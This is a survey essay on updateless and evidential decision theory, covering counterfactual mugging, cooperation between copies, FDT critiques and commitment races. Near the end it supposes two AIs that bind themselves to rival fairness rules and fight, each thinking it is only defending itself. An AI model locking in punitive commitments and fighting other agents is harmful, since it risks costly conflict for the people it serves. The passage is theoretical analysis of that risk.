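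This reply depends on treating everything a theory recommends, across all problems, as one enormous logical statement. A commenter objected that this takes the diagrams too seriously, because people draw them as practical models and can choose how much detail to include. One could draw a single node for what this style of reasoning recommends in a prisoner's dilemma, and have both agents depend on it. Without a rule for how coarse such a node may be, however, anyone who draws one relies on a judgement of similarity, much like an agent that counts correlation.

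A subtler proposal says that each agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the ideal theory, since both approximations depend on that output. Kollin suspects that this fails too, because each agent would expect the other to reason this way and cooperate, and would conclude that it could safely defect.

Taking correlation into account doesn't guarantee cooperation either. An agent with little computing power may fail to notice the correlation, and two agents that developed from different basic principles may correlate only weakly. Kollin concludes that anyone who wants an updateless agent to cooperate reliably with similar agents should prefer the evidential version. The argument for this is convincing, and it bears directly on functional decision theory. Kollin complains that a paper defending that theory assumes that a "close approximation" of one's own algorithm will do the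 same thing, without explaining why the theory entitles an agent to count on it.

### Estimating the correlation

An agent that relies on correlation has to estimate it. In March 2024 Martín Soto argued that there may be no fact for such an estimate to match. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's source code but can't work out what it will do. Alice believes that Bob will probably cooperate if she cooperates and probably defect if she defects. She will do only one of these, so she can check only one of the two beliefs.

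People and programs learn to judge such questions by trial and error on mathematical facts they can check, such as what a given program outputs. Two agents can become equally good at predicting those facts and still disagree about what would follow from an act that neither performs, because their answers depend on the priors and rules of thumb they started with.

Soto gives an example in which this does harm. Alice considers binding herself to a rule that would make cooperation easier. Her rules of thumb lead her to expect that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't adopt it. Bob's own reasoning suggests that he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and neither discovers a mistake, because Alice never tried the rule. This could happen repeatedly.

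Agents could escape this problem by occasionally acting at random to see what happens, but a random defection can also ruin a working arrangement. Soto suggested instead that two agents who disagree could pool their rules of thumb, test them all on the same mathematical questions, and trust the ones that do best. This assumes that rules that predict checkable facts well also predict well what would follow from acts that nobody performs. Soto was mildly optimistic, and gave about a 20% chance that this problem alone would stop superintelligent agents from coordinating.

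Copies that have spent years learning different things might make different estimates, unlike exact copies with the same observations.

niplav, in *Logical Correlation* (2025), tried to define a measure that wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion. The idea is that two programs are closely related if they produce similar outputs in similar ways. The first formula runs both programs on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and computes

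*D* = *d* + 1 − e^(−*S*).

Here *d* is the difference between the two final outputs. *S* adds up the differences between the two tapes at each step, counting back from the end and giving earlier steps less weight. *D* is zero if the two runs are identical, and a lower *D* means they are more closely related.

The formula gives some odd results. Two programs count as very different if one does exactly what the other does but with left and right reversed on the tape. A program that runs another and then flips every digit of its answer also counts as distant from it, although its output depends completely on the other's. A commenter added that a distance can't represent negative correlation.

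The second formula measures how much each cell of the tape contributes to a chosen digit of the output at each step, then compares the two programs' patterns after rearranging one tape to match the other as closely as possible. It works for the reversed program but gives the wrong result for two programs that do the same tasks in a different order. niplav calls the whole attempt premature.

A player in a prisoner's dilemma faces a more basic obstacle. To calculate *D*, the player must run the other program to the end, and by then it knows what the other will do. The player at the post office is in the same position. A usable measure would have to let the player determine how two programs are related without finding out what they do.

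Another commenter thought that the project started from a mistaken assumption, because programs hardly ever control one another and instead coordinate by both agreeing to follow a third program, a sort of contract, before its output is known. A policy that two copies share, and that each consults after seeing its own card, fits this description.

### Influence that runs in one direction

Once copies know different things, one may influence another without being influenced in return. Lukas Finnveden gives an example in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), in which Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that person has paid. (Whoever goes first gets a random report.) Each therefore knows roughly what the person on the right did, and has little influence over them. But none of them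 knows what the person on the left will do, so each still has influence over that person.

In a second game, each person has two buttons, which cost $1 each to press. One sends $3 to the person on the left, and the other sends $3 to the person on the right. Each person has an influence of 0.5 on the person to their left and none on the person to their right. Bob sits on Alice's left and Carol on her right.

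| What Alice does | What this makes Bob more likely to do | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Pays Bob | Pay Carol | −$1 |
| Pays Carol | Pay Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
| Pays both | Pay both | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |
| Pays nobody | Pay nobody | $0 |

Alice should pay Carol, over whom she has no influence. For Bob, the equivalent choice is to pay the person on *his* right, who is Alice. If all three reason this way, each pays $1 and receives $3.

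An EDT agent should therefore help the agents that can influence it, not the agents it can influence. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reaches the same answer for a similar chain of three agents. The last agent in any finite chain has nobody to influence, so the arrangement requires either a closed circle or an endless line. Oesterheld had found the same condition for chains in which each agent can benefit only the next.

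Now suppose the 0.5 reflects uncertainty, and each link in the circle is equally likely to have an influence of 1 or 0. Anyone can pay 10 cents to find out a given link's influence. Alice picks a policy before she looks, and each policy makes Bob more likely to adopt the corresponding one.

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected gain from Bob | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
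| Check whether Alice influences Bob, and pay Carol only if so | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Check whether Carol influences Alice, and pay Carol only if so | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice saves money if she pays only when she influences Bob, but under his version of this policy, Bob pays only when he influences Carol, which is half the time. So even when Alice influences Bob, he pays her only half the time. If Alice instead pays when Carol influences her, Bob's version is to pay when Alice influences him, so he pays in every case where her policy affects his.

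So Alice should investigate who can influence her, and has no reason to pay to find out whom she can influence. Finnveden called this conclusion "quite wild" and remained puzzled by it. When the influence is mutual, the result is closer to common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and their influence on each other is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Paying without checking loses each of them 10 cents on average. Checking first, and paying only if the influence is 0.5, gains each of them 25 cents on average, minus the cost of the check. Both should therefore check if it costs less than 25 cents.

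Alice must not take her own decision into account when she estimates Carol's influence on her. If she has decided to pay, she pays whether or not Carol does, so Carol's influence seems to be 1 − 1 = 0. If she has decided not to pay, it seems to be 0 − 0 = 0. Either way, she would conclude that nobody can influence her and that she need not help anyone.

Other evidence is safe, on average, under what Finnveden calls the "no prediction" assumption. Alice can affect only the single choice that Bob is making. Nothing else he observes, apart from the consequences of that choice, is any more likely if she does one thing than if she does another:

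P(Bob observes *O* | Alice does *X*) = P(Bob observes *O* | Alice does *Y*).

The same holds for every pair of agents, and they correlate only because they may be running similar algorithms. In Christiano's terms, *R* is zero. Suppose Alice is about to learn whether some fact *e* is true. Because Carol's act makes no difference to the probability of *e*, Carol's influence on Alice is the average

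P(*e*) × (her influence if *e* is true) + P(not *e*) × (her influence if *e* is false).

Learning about *e* may raise or lower Carol's influence, but it can't be expected to do either. The assumption behind this fails in the first circle, where players see what their neighbours did, and that knowledge predictably destroys influence.

### Choosing a successor

Finnveden's other main result concerns agents that choose who will act for them. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other's side $10. Each successor can be either an agent that always defects or an updateless EDT agent that uses its creator's prior and values. Under both Alice's and Bob's priors, two such updateless agents will almost certainly act alike.

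Alice is an EDT agent. She thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either kind of successor, and that her own choice is no evidence about what he chooses or what his successor does. If she chooses the updateless agent, it will compare paying with keeping. If it pays, Bob's successor probably pays too, provided it is also updateless, so paying is worth

−$1 + 50% × $10 = $4.

If it keeps the dollar, an updateless successor on Bob's side probably does the same, so keeping is worth about $0. It therefore pays.

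Alice makes a different comparison. Suppose that an updateless successor on Bob's side would pay, for the same reason.

| Alice's successor | If Bob's is updateless | If Bob's always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless agent | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| Agent that always defects | $10 | $0 | $5 |

She chooses the one that always defects. If Bob has the same beliefs, he makes the same choice, and both get nothing, whereas two updateless successors would have earned $9 each.

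Alice and her possible updateless successor have the same prior and values, but they evaluate different acts. The successor's decision to pay is evidence about what Bob's successor will do, while Alice's decision about which successor to build is not evidence about anything on Bob's side. Bob's successor will do the same thing whichever one she builds, so she does not see the updateless successor's influence as a reason to build it.

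If Alice and Bob were exact copies in identical situations, each would expect the other to choose the same successor, and both would build the updateless one. With these stakes, an influence of more than 1/10 on Bob's choice would be enough for Alice to build it. Her decision depends on the correlation between the parents when they choose. Two copies that have diverged too much to influence each other can't regain that influence by building similar successors, and an EDT agent that can redesign itself has no reason to try. Finnveden concludes that such an agent would turn itself into something that keeps helping whoever could influence its parent, rather than into an ordinary updateless agent.

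The result depends on the "no prediction" assumption. Suppose each successor could see what kind of agent it was facing, and the updateless ones paid only each other. Reciprocity would then give Alice a reason to cooperate, which correlation did not, because an updateless successor would be worth 50% × $9 = $4.50 to her and one that always defects would be worth nothing.

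## 2010 to 2026: Is it rational to keep to a policy that now costs you?

When only the copy that sees red can act in the colour game, each copy would want, before the toss, a policy of paying. Once a copy has seen red, though, paying only costs it $1. People who argue about whether it should pay are often answering different questions. One is whether the copy would have committed itself to paying if it could have before the toss. Another is whether someone designing such an agent should make it pay. The disagreement among philosophers is mostly about a third question, whether paying is rational once the copy has seen a red card.

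According to LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging*, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance to paying Omega should do so, but they disagree about what someone who hasn't committed should do.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Some philosophers have used this agreement to defend standard decision theory. In 2004 Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagined Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, which is worth −10 to her. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts each one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, but would have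 had 0 if she had refused them all.

If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to stopping after, say, a hundred pieces. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that her trouble comes from lacking this ability, not from a fault in decision theory. Meacham (2010) rejects this defense in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, so doing well in it doesn't make up for doing badly in the original. The defense might work if every decision rule led agents who can't bind themselves to disaster, but Meacham describes one that does not.

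His agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. A strategy, S, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of its current beliefs, its current utilities and its options. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy is

CoEU(S) = Σ c₀(w : S) × u₀(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, u₀ is the agent's initial utility function, and c₀(w : S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows S. The agent picks the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that the strategy assigns to its present problem. Reading the supposition causally gives one version of the theory, and reading it as evidence gives another. These are close to updateless CDT and updateless EDT, and Meacham published them in the same year that Dai posted UDT1.1.

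An example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius shows how updating can lose a gambler money. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox either way, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. She should expect to lose $7 over the ten games, while someone who always bets on the Yankees should expect to win $7.

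After either message, betting on the Red Sox looks $1 better than betting on the Yankees. Before the message, it is $1.40 worse per game, because a gambler with a policy of backing the Yankees hears good news more often. This is a strong argument against an EDT that updates, since the same person bears the losses in the actual world. It is a weaker argument for choosing policies, because an ordinary CDT agent, who ignores the predictor, also backs the Yankees.

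Meacham expects people to ask why an agent should act on probabilities it no longer holds. He answers that if "should" already means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, anyone who asks this is assuming the view he disputes. His case for his own rule depends on whether its answers are intuitively correct. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni objects to this style of argument because it starts from a verdict about what to do and works back to a reason for it. The same objection applies equally to critics who reject a theory because they dislike its verdicts.

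Barnett reaches a similar rule while keeping CDT's view that only causal dependence matters. Predictors and simulators respond to what an agent would do in various situations, so the agent should consider the effects of its policy instead of those of a single act. The policy then has to exist early enough to cause the prediction, and Barnett has to explain what a policy is and when it exists. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that two related theories, cohesive and functional decision theory, agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem, so the problem can't show what is distinctively wrong with EDT.

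### A mugging on both sides of the coin

In the original mugging, an agent that pays after tails gets nothing for it. Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev independently proposed a variant without this feature. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. Omega then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails |
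|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that cares about its counterfactual selves pays whether the coin lands heads or tails, and nets $9,900 either way. An agent that ignores them reasons that Omega has already made its prediction, so it keeps its $100 and gains $0 either way.

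The table has the same structure as the one for the colour game with two choosers, but here the other player is the same agent in another possible world instead of a copy in another room. An agent that has seen heads would most like its policy to be paying only on tails, just as the red copy would most like only blue to pay.

The variant makes it hard to maintain that what one would have done in other circumstances never matters. But it doesn't show that an agent should pay in the original mugging. Someone could pay in the variant because the $9,900 is real money in her own world, and still refuse in the original because the $10,000 is not. The variant also doesn't require giving up updating altogether. An EDT agent that has seen heads will pay if paying raises the probability that it would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point, and many agents could reasonably believe that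 it does.

### Who gets the money

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) draws a distinction that applies to these cases. In what he calls all-upside cases, the agent that follows the updateless policy is itself better off. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist, so the claim that the policy is better depends entirely on the prior.

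| Case | If the agent's policy is to pay | If its policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Colour game, both copies choose | $9 | $0 |
| Colour game, only red chooses, after red | −$1 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Symmetric mugging | $9,900 | $0 |

Giving to a copy that has seen something different is all-upside if the copy can give back and follows the same policy, and mixed-upside if the copy can't give back. Number 1 in Oesterheld's list is in the mixed-upside position because there is nobody before her to receive from.

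A single policy can also contain both types. In the faulty-equipment version of the colour game, paying on both colours is best ex ante. When the lamp is off, the red copy gets $9. When the lamp is on, the red copy pays $1 and receives 40 cents, so it would have been better off if nobody had paid.

A commenter on Demski's post explained the distinction by saying that the agent in the mugging faces the choice whatever it does, whereas in an all-upside case, choosing differently can mean that its present situation never arises. Parfit's hitchhiker is a clear example of an all-upside case if the motorist never makes mistakes, because a man who would refuse to pay never gets home. If she is right only 99% of the time, the distinction becomes a matter of degree, because a few refusers also get home and are $1,000 richer than the payers who get home.

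### What isn't on the table

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In one of his examples, a blackmailer will ruin a man unless the man pays $1. The blackmailer is fallible but extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing similar will ever happen to the man again. Under the theory, he should refuse, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because a blackmailer has already approached the man, and avoiding that is "not something you can choose".

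Refusing isn't always the best policy when judged in advance, either. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers equally often. A refuser then does better on average only if the blackmailer is wrong in fewer than about one in a million cases. Schwarz objects to refusing even when the blackmailer is that accurate.

A LessWrong commenter, dxu, replied that the man can't assume he is real. He might be the hypothetical victim the blackmailer is imagining, and if he refuses, he very likely is. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. dxu's argument is somewhat convincing if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation whose experiences match the man's, but much less so if the blackmailer relies on gossip about the man's character.

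Schwarz also questions the claim that agents who follow such policies do better. Of two people who have both received the threat, the one who pays does far better than the one who refuses, though the one who refuses may do better over a whole life, once we count how often each is threatened. He accepts that selfish agents might often get more over a lifetime by following Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but he thinks a fairer test compares how agents do across many decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose. He admits that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

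The case he raises that is hardest for the other side is about a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. If that theory recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends that he have them.

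The reasoning closely resembles the hitchhiker's, because in both cases a near-copy's earlier choice explains why the agent is there to choose. A commenter objected that the father must have faced the same problem, and the grandfather before him, so somebody at the start must have had children for another reason. The objection shows that the case is odd, but the present man can still face it if one of his ancestors did have children for another reason. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because of what a near-copy did needs to explain why the son should decide differently.

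### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill turned a similar complaint into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). It holds that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the option with the highest utility.

This principle forbids paying Omega after tails. It also forbids the red copy from paying when only that copy can choose, and the hitchhiker from paying once he is home, although his is usually an all-upside case. It doesn't apply to the colour game with two choosers, because a copy that sees red doesn't yet know whether the blue copy will pay. It also doesn't apply to the symmetric mugging if the agent doesn't know what Omega has predicted.

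MacAskill illustrates the principle with two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the chooser slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the chooser, intending to plant the bomb only if the simulation took the right-hand box. She left a note saying that it did. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The chooser is the last person in the universe and will never face such a prediction again.

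MacAskill argues that under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory the chooser should take the left-hand box and burn, while under both CDT and EDT the chooser should pay the $100. Judged by the prior probabilities, a policy of taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time and leads to death once in a trillion trillion times. That makes it the better policy unless the chooser values avoiding that death at more than $100 trillion trillion.

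A commenter pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it and the chooser have different observations, so a policy can treat them differently. The best policy is then to take the left-hand box if it looks empty and the right-hand box if the left one holds a bomb, so an updateless agent survives. The agent burns only if the simulation also saw a bomb, because then the two have the same input and must give the same output.

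Demski replied to MacAskill that an updateless agent's choice is best according to the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind some procedure that puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations the procedure might produce. Nearly every agent with the policy of taking the left-hand box finds it empty.

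MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by the agent's prior. In his example, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He suggested that, by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski answered that "eat whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy by her prior than "always eat avocado", so an updateless agent eats the hummus.

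Demski is right about the sandwiches. His answer about the bomb explains why someone would want to have the policy beforehand, but it is less persuasive as advice to the chooser, who knows which outcome the procedure has produced. The policy's success in the other outcomes won't persuade a chooser who doubts that those outcomes still matter. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) instead defends Yudkowsky and Soares by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. That explains why the prediction would have been different if the procedure's output had been different, but MacAskill's principle concerns what to do when the agent already knows the prediction.

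MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two run the same algorithm if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". This is a problem for any theory on which an agent controls whatever shares its algorithm. It matters less for an updateless EDT agent, which needs only a correlation between its policy and what the other process does.

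### Updating and accepting the loss

DiGiovanni defends an agent that updates and knowingly does badly ex ante. A Sleeping Beauty who counts like a thirder and follows EDT lost $5 on the bookmaker's bets however the coin landed. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates two versions of her situation. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she sees that the bets together guarantee a loss and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she should take the second bet too, because she wakes up believing that tails is more likely and the bet looks good given that belief.

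He accepts that the two choices together lose money, but denies that the second is therefore a mistake. He argues that when she wakes, she can no longer choose between pairs of bets, only whether to take the bet she is offered, and that the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He compares this with the view that an agent should commit to paying Omega if it can, but needn't pay if it was "born into" the problem.

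DiGiovanni argues that a belief can still be useful to an agent who would commit herself not to act on it, because EDT ranks the acts that are available and a commitment removes some of them. She can consistently use the belief when she has a choice to make and not use it when she doesn't.

DiGiovanni's position seems coherent, though it has practical drawbacks. His agent needs to foresee each problem and have some way of binding itself, as McClennen's sophisticated chooser did, and it loses whenever it can't do both. DiGiovanni also admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be best ex ante. He and Schwarz both think the disagreement ultimately rests on principles that neither side can prove to the other.

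### What to build

A designer can recommend a policy without deciding whether each act under it is rational. Schwarz describes an engineer designing an agent to get as much utility as possible over its lifetime. The best design depends on the world the agent will live in. For example, if powerful people punish every agent that follows Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the engineer should build an agent that doesn't follow it.

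In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, silence is never worse, because the two serve ten years in total whatever she does if the twin confesses, and her silence reduces the total from ten years to two if the twin stays silent.

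The same design works in the colour game. A red copy that values both copies' money equally will pay $1 to send the other copy $10, even after updating and even if it is the only one that can choose. For real copies that have diverged, this is a serious and arguably simpler alternative to updatelessness. The design doesn't make an agent pay Omega, because the payment benefits nobody in the actual world, but Schwarz thinks problems with such reliable predictors practically never arise.

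MacAskill prefers to use CDT to assess acts, characters and rules separately. He can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because other people can often recognise such a person or will meet her again. This is similar to Parfit's view of the hitchhiker. But it doesn't support cooperating with a copy that is already out of reach, because changing one's character then has no effect on the copy. MacAskill adds that the best decision procedure for a real agent would be a collection of practical rules of thumb rather than any of the standard theories.

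Barnett likewise separates the question of what to program into an AI from the question of what is ideally rational. An engineer may ignore a strange case because no AI will ever meet it, but a theory of rational choice has to cover such cases too. Calling MacAskill's bomb case unrealistic therefore doesn't answer his objection.

### Following a rule, or keeping faith with a past self

Even if a designer has good reason to build an agent that pays Omega, it is hard to imagine what the agent could be thinking when it pays. McAllister suggested that we might see it as a kind of deontologist, someone who judges acts by whether they follow the right rule and not by their results. The agent is usually pictured as caring about every possible world in proportion to that world's prior probability. McAllister's agent cares only about the actual world, and all it wants there is to do whatever a fixed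 calculation ranks highest. The calculation includes other possible worlds, but the agent needn't believe that they exist or care what happens in them.

On this reading, the agent loses $100 but gets everything it wants, because it has done the right thing. The two pictures predict the same behaviour. McAllister's makes that behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't give people a reason to adopt the rule if they lack this attachment to it. He later accepted that his reading covers only agents whose utility function assigns each world a fixed weight and a separate value, which Dai's original theory doesn't require.

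In 2026 a LessWrong contributor suggested treating updateless decision theory as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that committing in advance can be worthwhile, so on this view an agent should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The agent can accept that paying Omega or taking the box with the bomb is irrational in the ordinary sense, and still do it out of loyalty to its past self. Much of the technical work on the theory then becomes an attempt to specify what this general commitment covers.

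This has the advantage of asking for agreement only where there already is some, but it can't fully replace the disputed claim. Before the toss, an agent that expects to meet Omega has a good reason to commit, but an agent that has made no general commitment and first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails does not. And if someone bound by a general commitment asks why she should keep it now that she only loses by it, she faces the same question as the hitchhiker who is already home and has yet to pay his driver.

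An agent who keeps to an earlier policy also has to decide which past self's policy to follow. In an exchange with DiGiovanni, Dai argued that an agent will often want its later selves to be updateless, because they will know more and be better at working out what to do. Most agents at any time would then descend from ones that had made this change, and Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if hardly anyone did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors committed them to not updating, and that he is under no such commitment.

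Dai then imagined DiGiovanni deciding, years later, to judge policies by the prior he had held in 2024. Dai suggested that DiGiovanni might then realize he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about updatelessness, and go back to the prior he held at that age instead. DiGiovanni didn't see a mistake in his present view that such a change would correct. He also doubted that returning to an old prior would help him cooperate with agents who had once been in a similar position but had since learned different things, because he thought their decisions would by then be much less correlated with his.

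## 2016 to 2026: How much an updateless agent should ignore

An updateless agent must keep relying on the beliefs it held when it chose its policy. If DiGiovanni had gone back to the prior he held at fifteen, he would have had to rely on those estimates for the rest of his life. Dai's algorithms don't specify when an agent should fix its prior. Fixing it early lets the agent cooperate with more of its possible selves, but it also means choosing a policy with less knowledge of the world.

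### Between updating and not updating

An agent can update on some facts and not on others. In the version of the colour game with faulty equipment, the red copy sees a card and a lamp. It could update on both, on neither, on the card alone or on the lamp alone. Updating on neither is the most updateless option and updating on both is the least, but the other two have no obvious ranking. Soto therefore describes the possibilities as a lattice instead of a single scale.

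In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that only an agent that updates on nothing is stable over time. If an agent will update on some fact, someone could set up a counterfactual mugging that depends on that fact, which would give the agent a reason to commit to a policy before learning it. An agent that settles its whole policy at the start and never revises it has no such reason, but it keeps every mistake that went into the policy.

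An agent could avoid this trade-off if it knew in advance exactly when knowing a fact would help and when it would hurt, but real agents seldom know this so precisely. Soto imagines an agent that expects to need a distant digit of pi only if a quiz host asks for it. The agent could commit to working out the digit on stage, answering, and then forgetting it.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. This is right about anything the agent's prior already covers, so the commuter can look at the sky without harming his policy. Soto is more concerned with agents that must choose a policy before they have thought everything through. If such an agent learns more and then decides which information to use, its decision already depends on what it learned, and its possible selves may no longer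 agree.

### The same coin every week

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns every week after the mugging, forever, and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

By the agent's prior, *n* weeks of paying are worth $4,950 × *n*, so if it should pay once, it should pay every time. After a hundred weeks it has handed over $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known all along isn't actual. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by then. That feeling doesn't show an error in the calculation, but it shows how much an agent commits to when it refuses to update.

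The agent does worse if its prior was poor to begin with. It needs a broad prior to learn about whatever world it finds itself in, but a broad prior gives some weight to very strange worlds. Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of refusing muggings. If the prior gives Earth and Lizard World equal weight, an agent on Earth will refuse Omega whenever the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950, no matter how long it has lived on Earth without seeing any sign of Lizard World. No-mega posed the same difficulty, but a broad prior contains a vast number of such beings. The claim that an updateless agent pays Omega assumes that nothing else in its prior outweighs the offer.

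Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent must act on a prior updated on its experience up to some earlier date, and that date must keep moving forward without limit. With a ten-year lag, for example, the agent would pay Omega for ten years and then stop, though it would still pay in muggings based on more recent coins. Demski doesn't insist on the condition, and it has the flaw Soto identified, since the agent would now prefer its later selves to keep paying.

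### Commitment races

Bad priors are especially harmful when two agents try to influence each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | Both get $0 | Alice loses $10, Bob gains $10 |
| Alice dares | Alice gains $10, Bob loses $10 | Both lose $100 |

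If Alice waits to see what Bob does, her best reply is to do the opposite. Bob can work this out, so he dares, and she loses $10. She does better if she visibly throws away her steering wheel before he has decided, because he will then swerve.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can lead both sides to commit too soon. It matters who takes account of whose decision, not who acts first by the clock. If Alice works out by reasoning alone that Bob will dare, she is in the same position as if she had watched him do it. She therefore has a reason to stop thinking about him and commit.

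Let *r* be the probability Alice assigns to Bob noticing her commitment and giving way, and 1 − *r* the probability that he has already committed to daring. Committing is worth $10 × *r* − $100 × (1 − *r*) to her, and waiting costs her $10, so she should commit if *r* is above 9/11, or about 82%. If both drivers put *r* at 90%, each values committing at −$1 and waiting at −$10, so both commit and each loses $100.

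Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents in such a race have a reason to do it as early as possible. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and one of them can use at most $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives $33.33 to the AI with the $50 limit and $66.67 to the other. If each AI has committed to the rule that favours it, they will fight, each believing that it is only defending itself.

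Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this is the most likely outcome. Soon after hearing of the idea, he resolved to be updateless himself, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

A commenter on Soto's essay suggested that agents could discourage such commitments by not always making the best reply to them. Suppose Alice's policy is to dare 10% of the time even when she knows that Bob has committed to daring. Bob then expects to lose $1 by committing, so he would do better to agree that both should swerve. If he commits anyway, Alice loses $19 on average instead of $10. Soto answered that Bob might have his own policy of punishing people whose idea of fairness differs from his, so the outcome still depends on what each expects of the other. He seems right, because Alice's policy deters Bob only if he thinks about it before committing, and the race gives him a reason not to.

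It isn't clear whether updateless agents would do well in a world of such conflicts. An agent that commits to not giving way wins a lot when others give way and loses a lot when they don't, so agents that keep updating might last longer, as cautious gamblers do. But agents that keep updating might also lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same high level of updatelessness and easily avoid these races.

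### A coin made of mathematics

The agent in the original mugging could imagine the coin landing the other way, but in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money.

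An agent that hasn't worked out the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, calculates that a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that the world in which it would have gained is contradictory.

Nesov explains how Omega might nevertheless predict what the agent would do in such a world. Omega finds the step in the agent's program that computes whether the digit is even, replaces the result with its opposite, and runs the rest of the program. A commenter objected that the prediction then depends on how Omega's program makes the replacement, and that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if an even number were odd. The difficulty is smaller if the agent only receives a message about the digit, because Omega can then run the agent's program on the message "the digit is even".

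*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post about a similar mugging, gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi, but is writing a program that will be able to, which could be its own later self. The AI must decide whether the program should pay Omega if asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write a program that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

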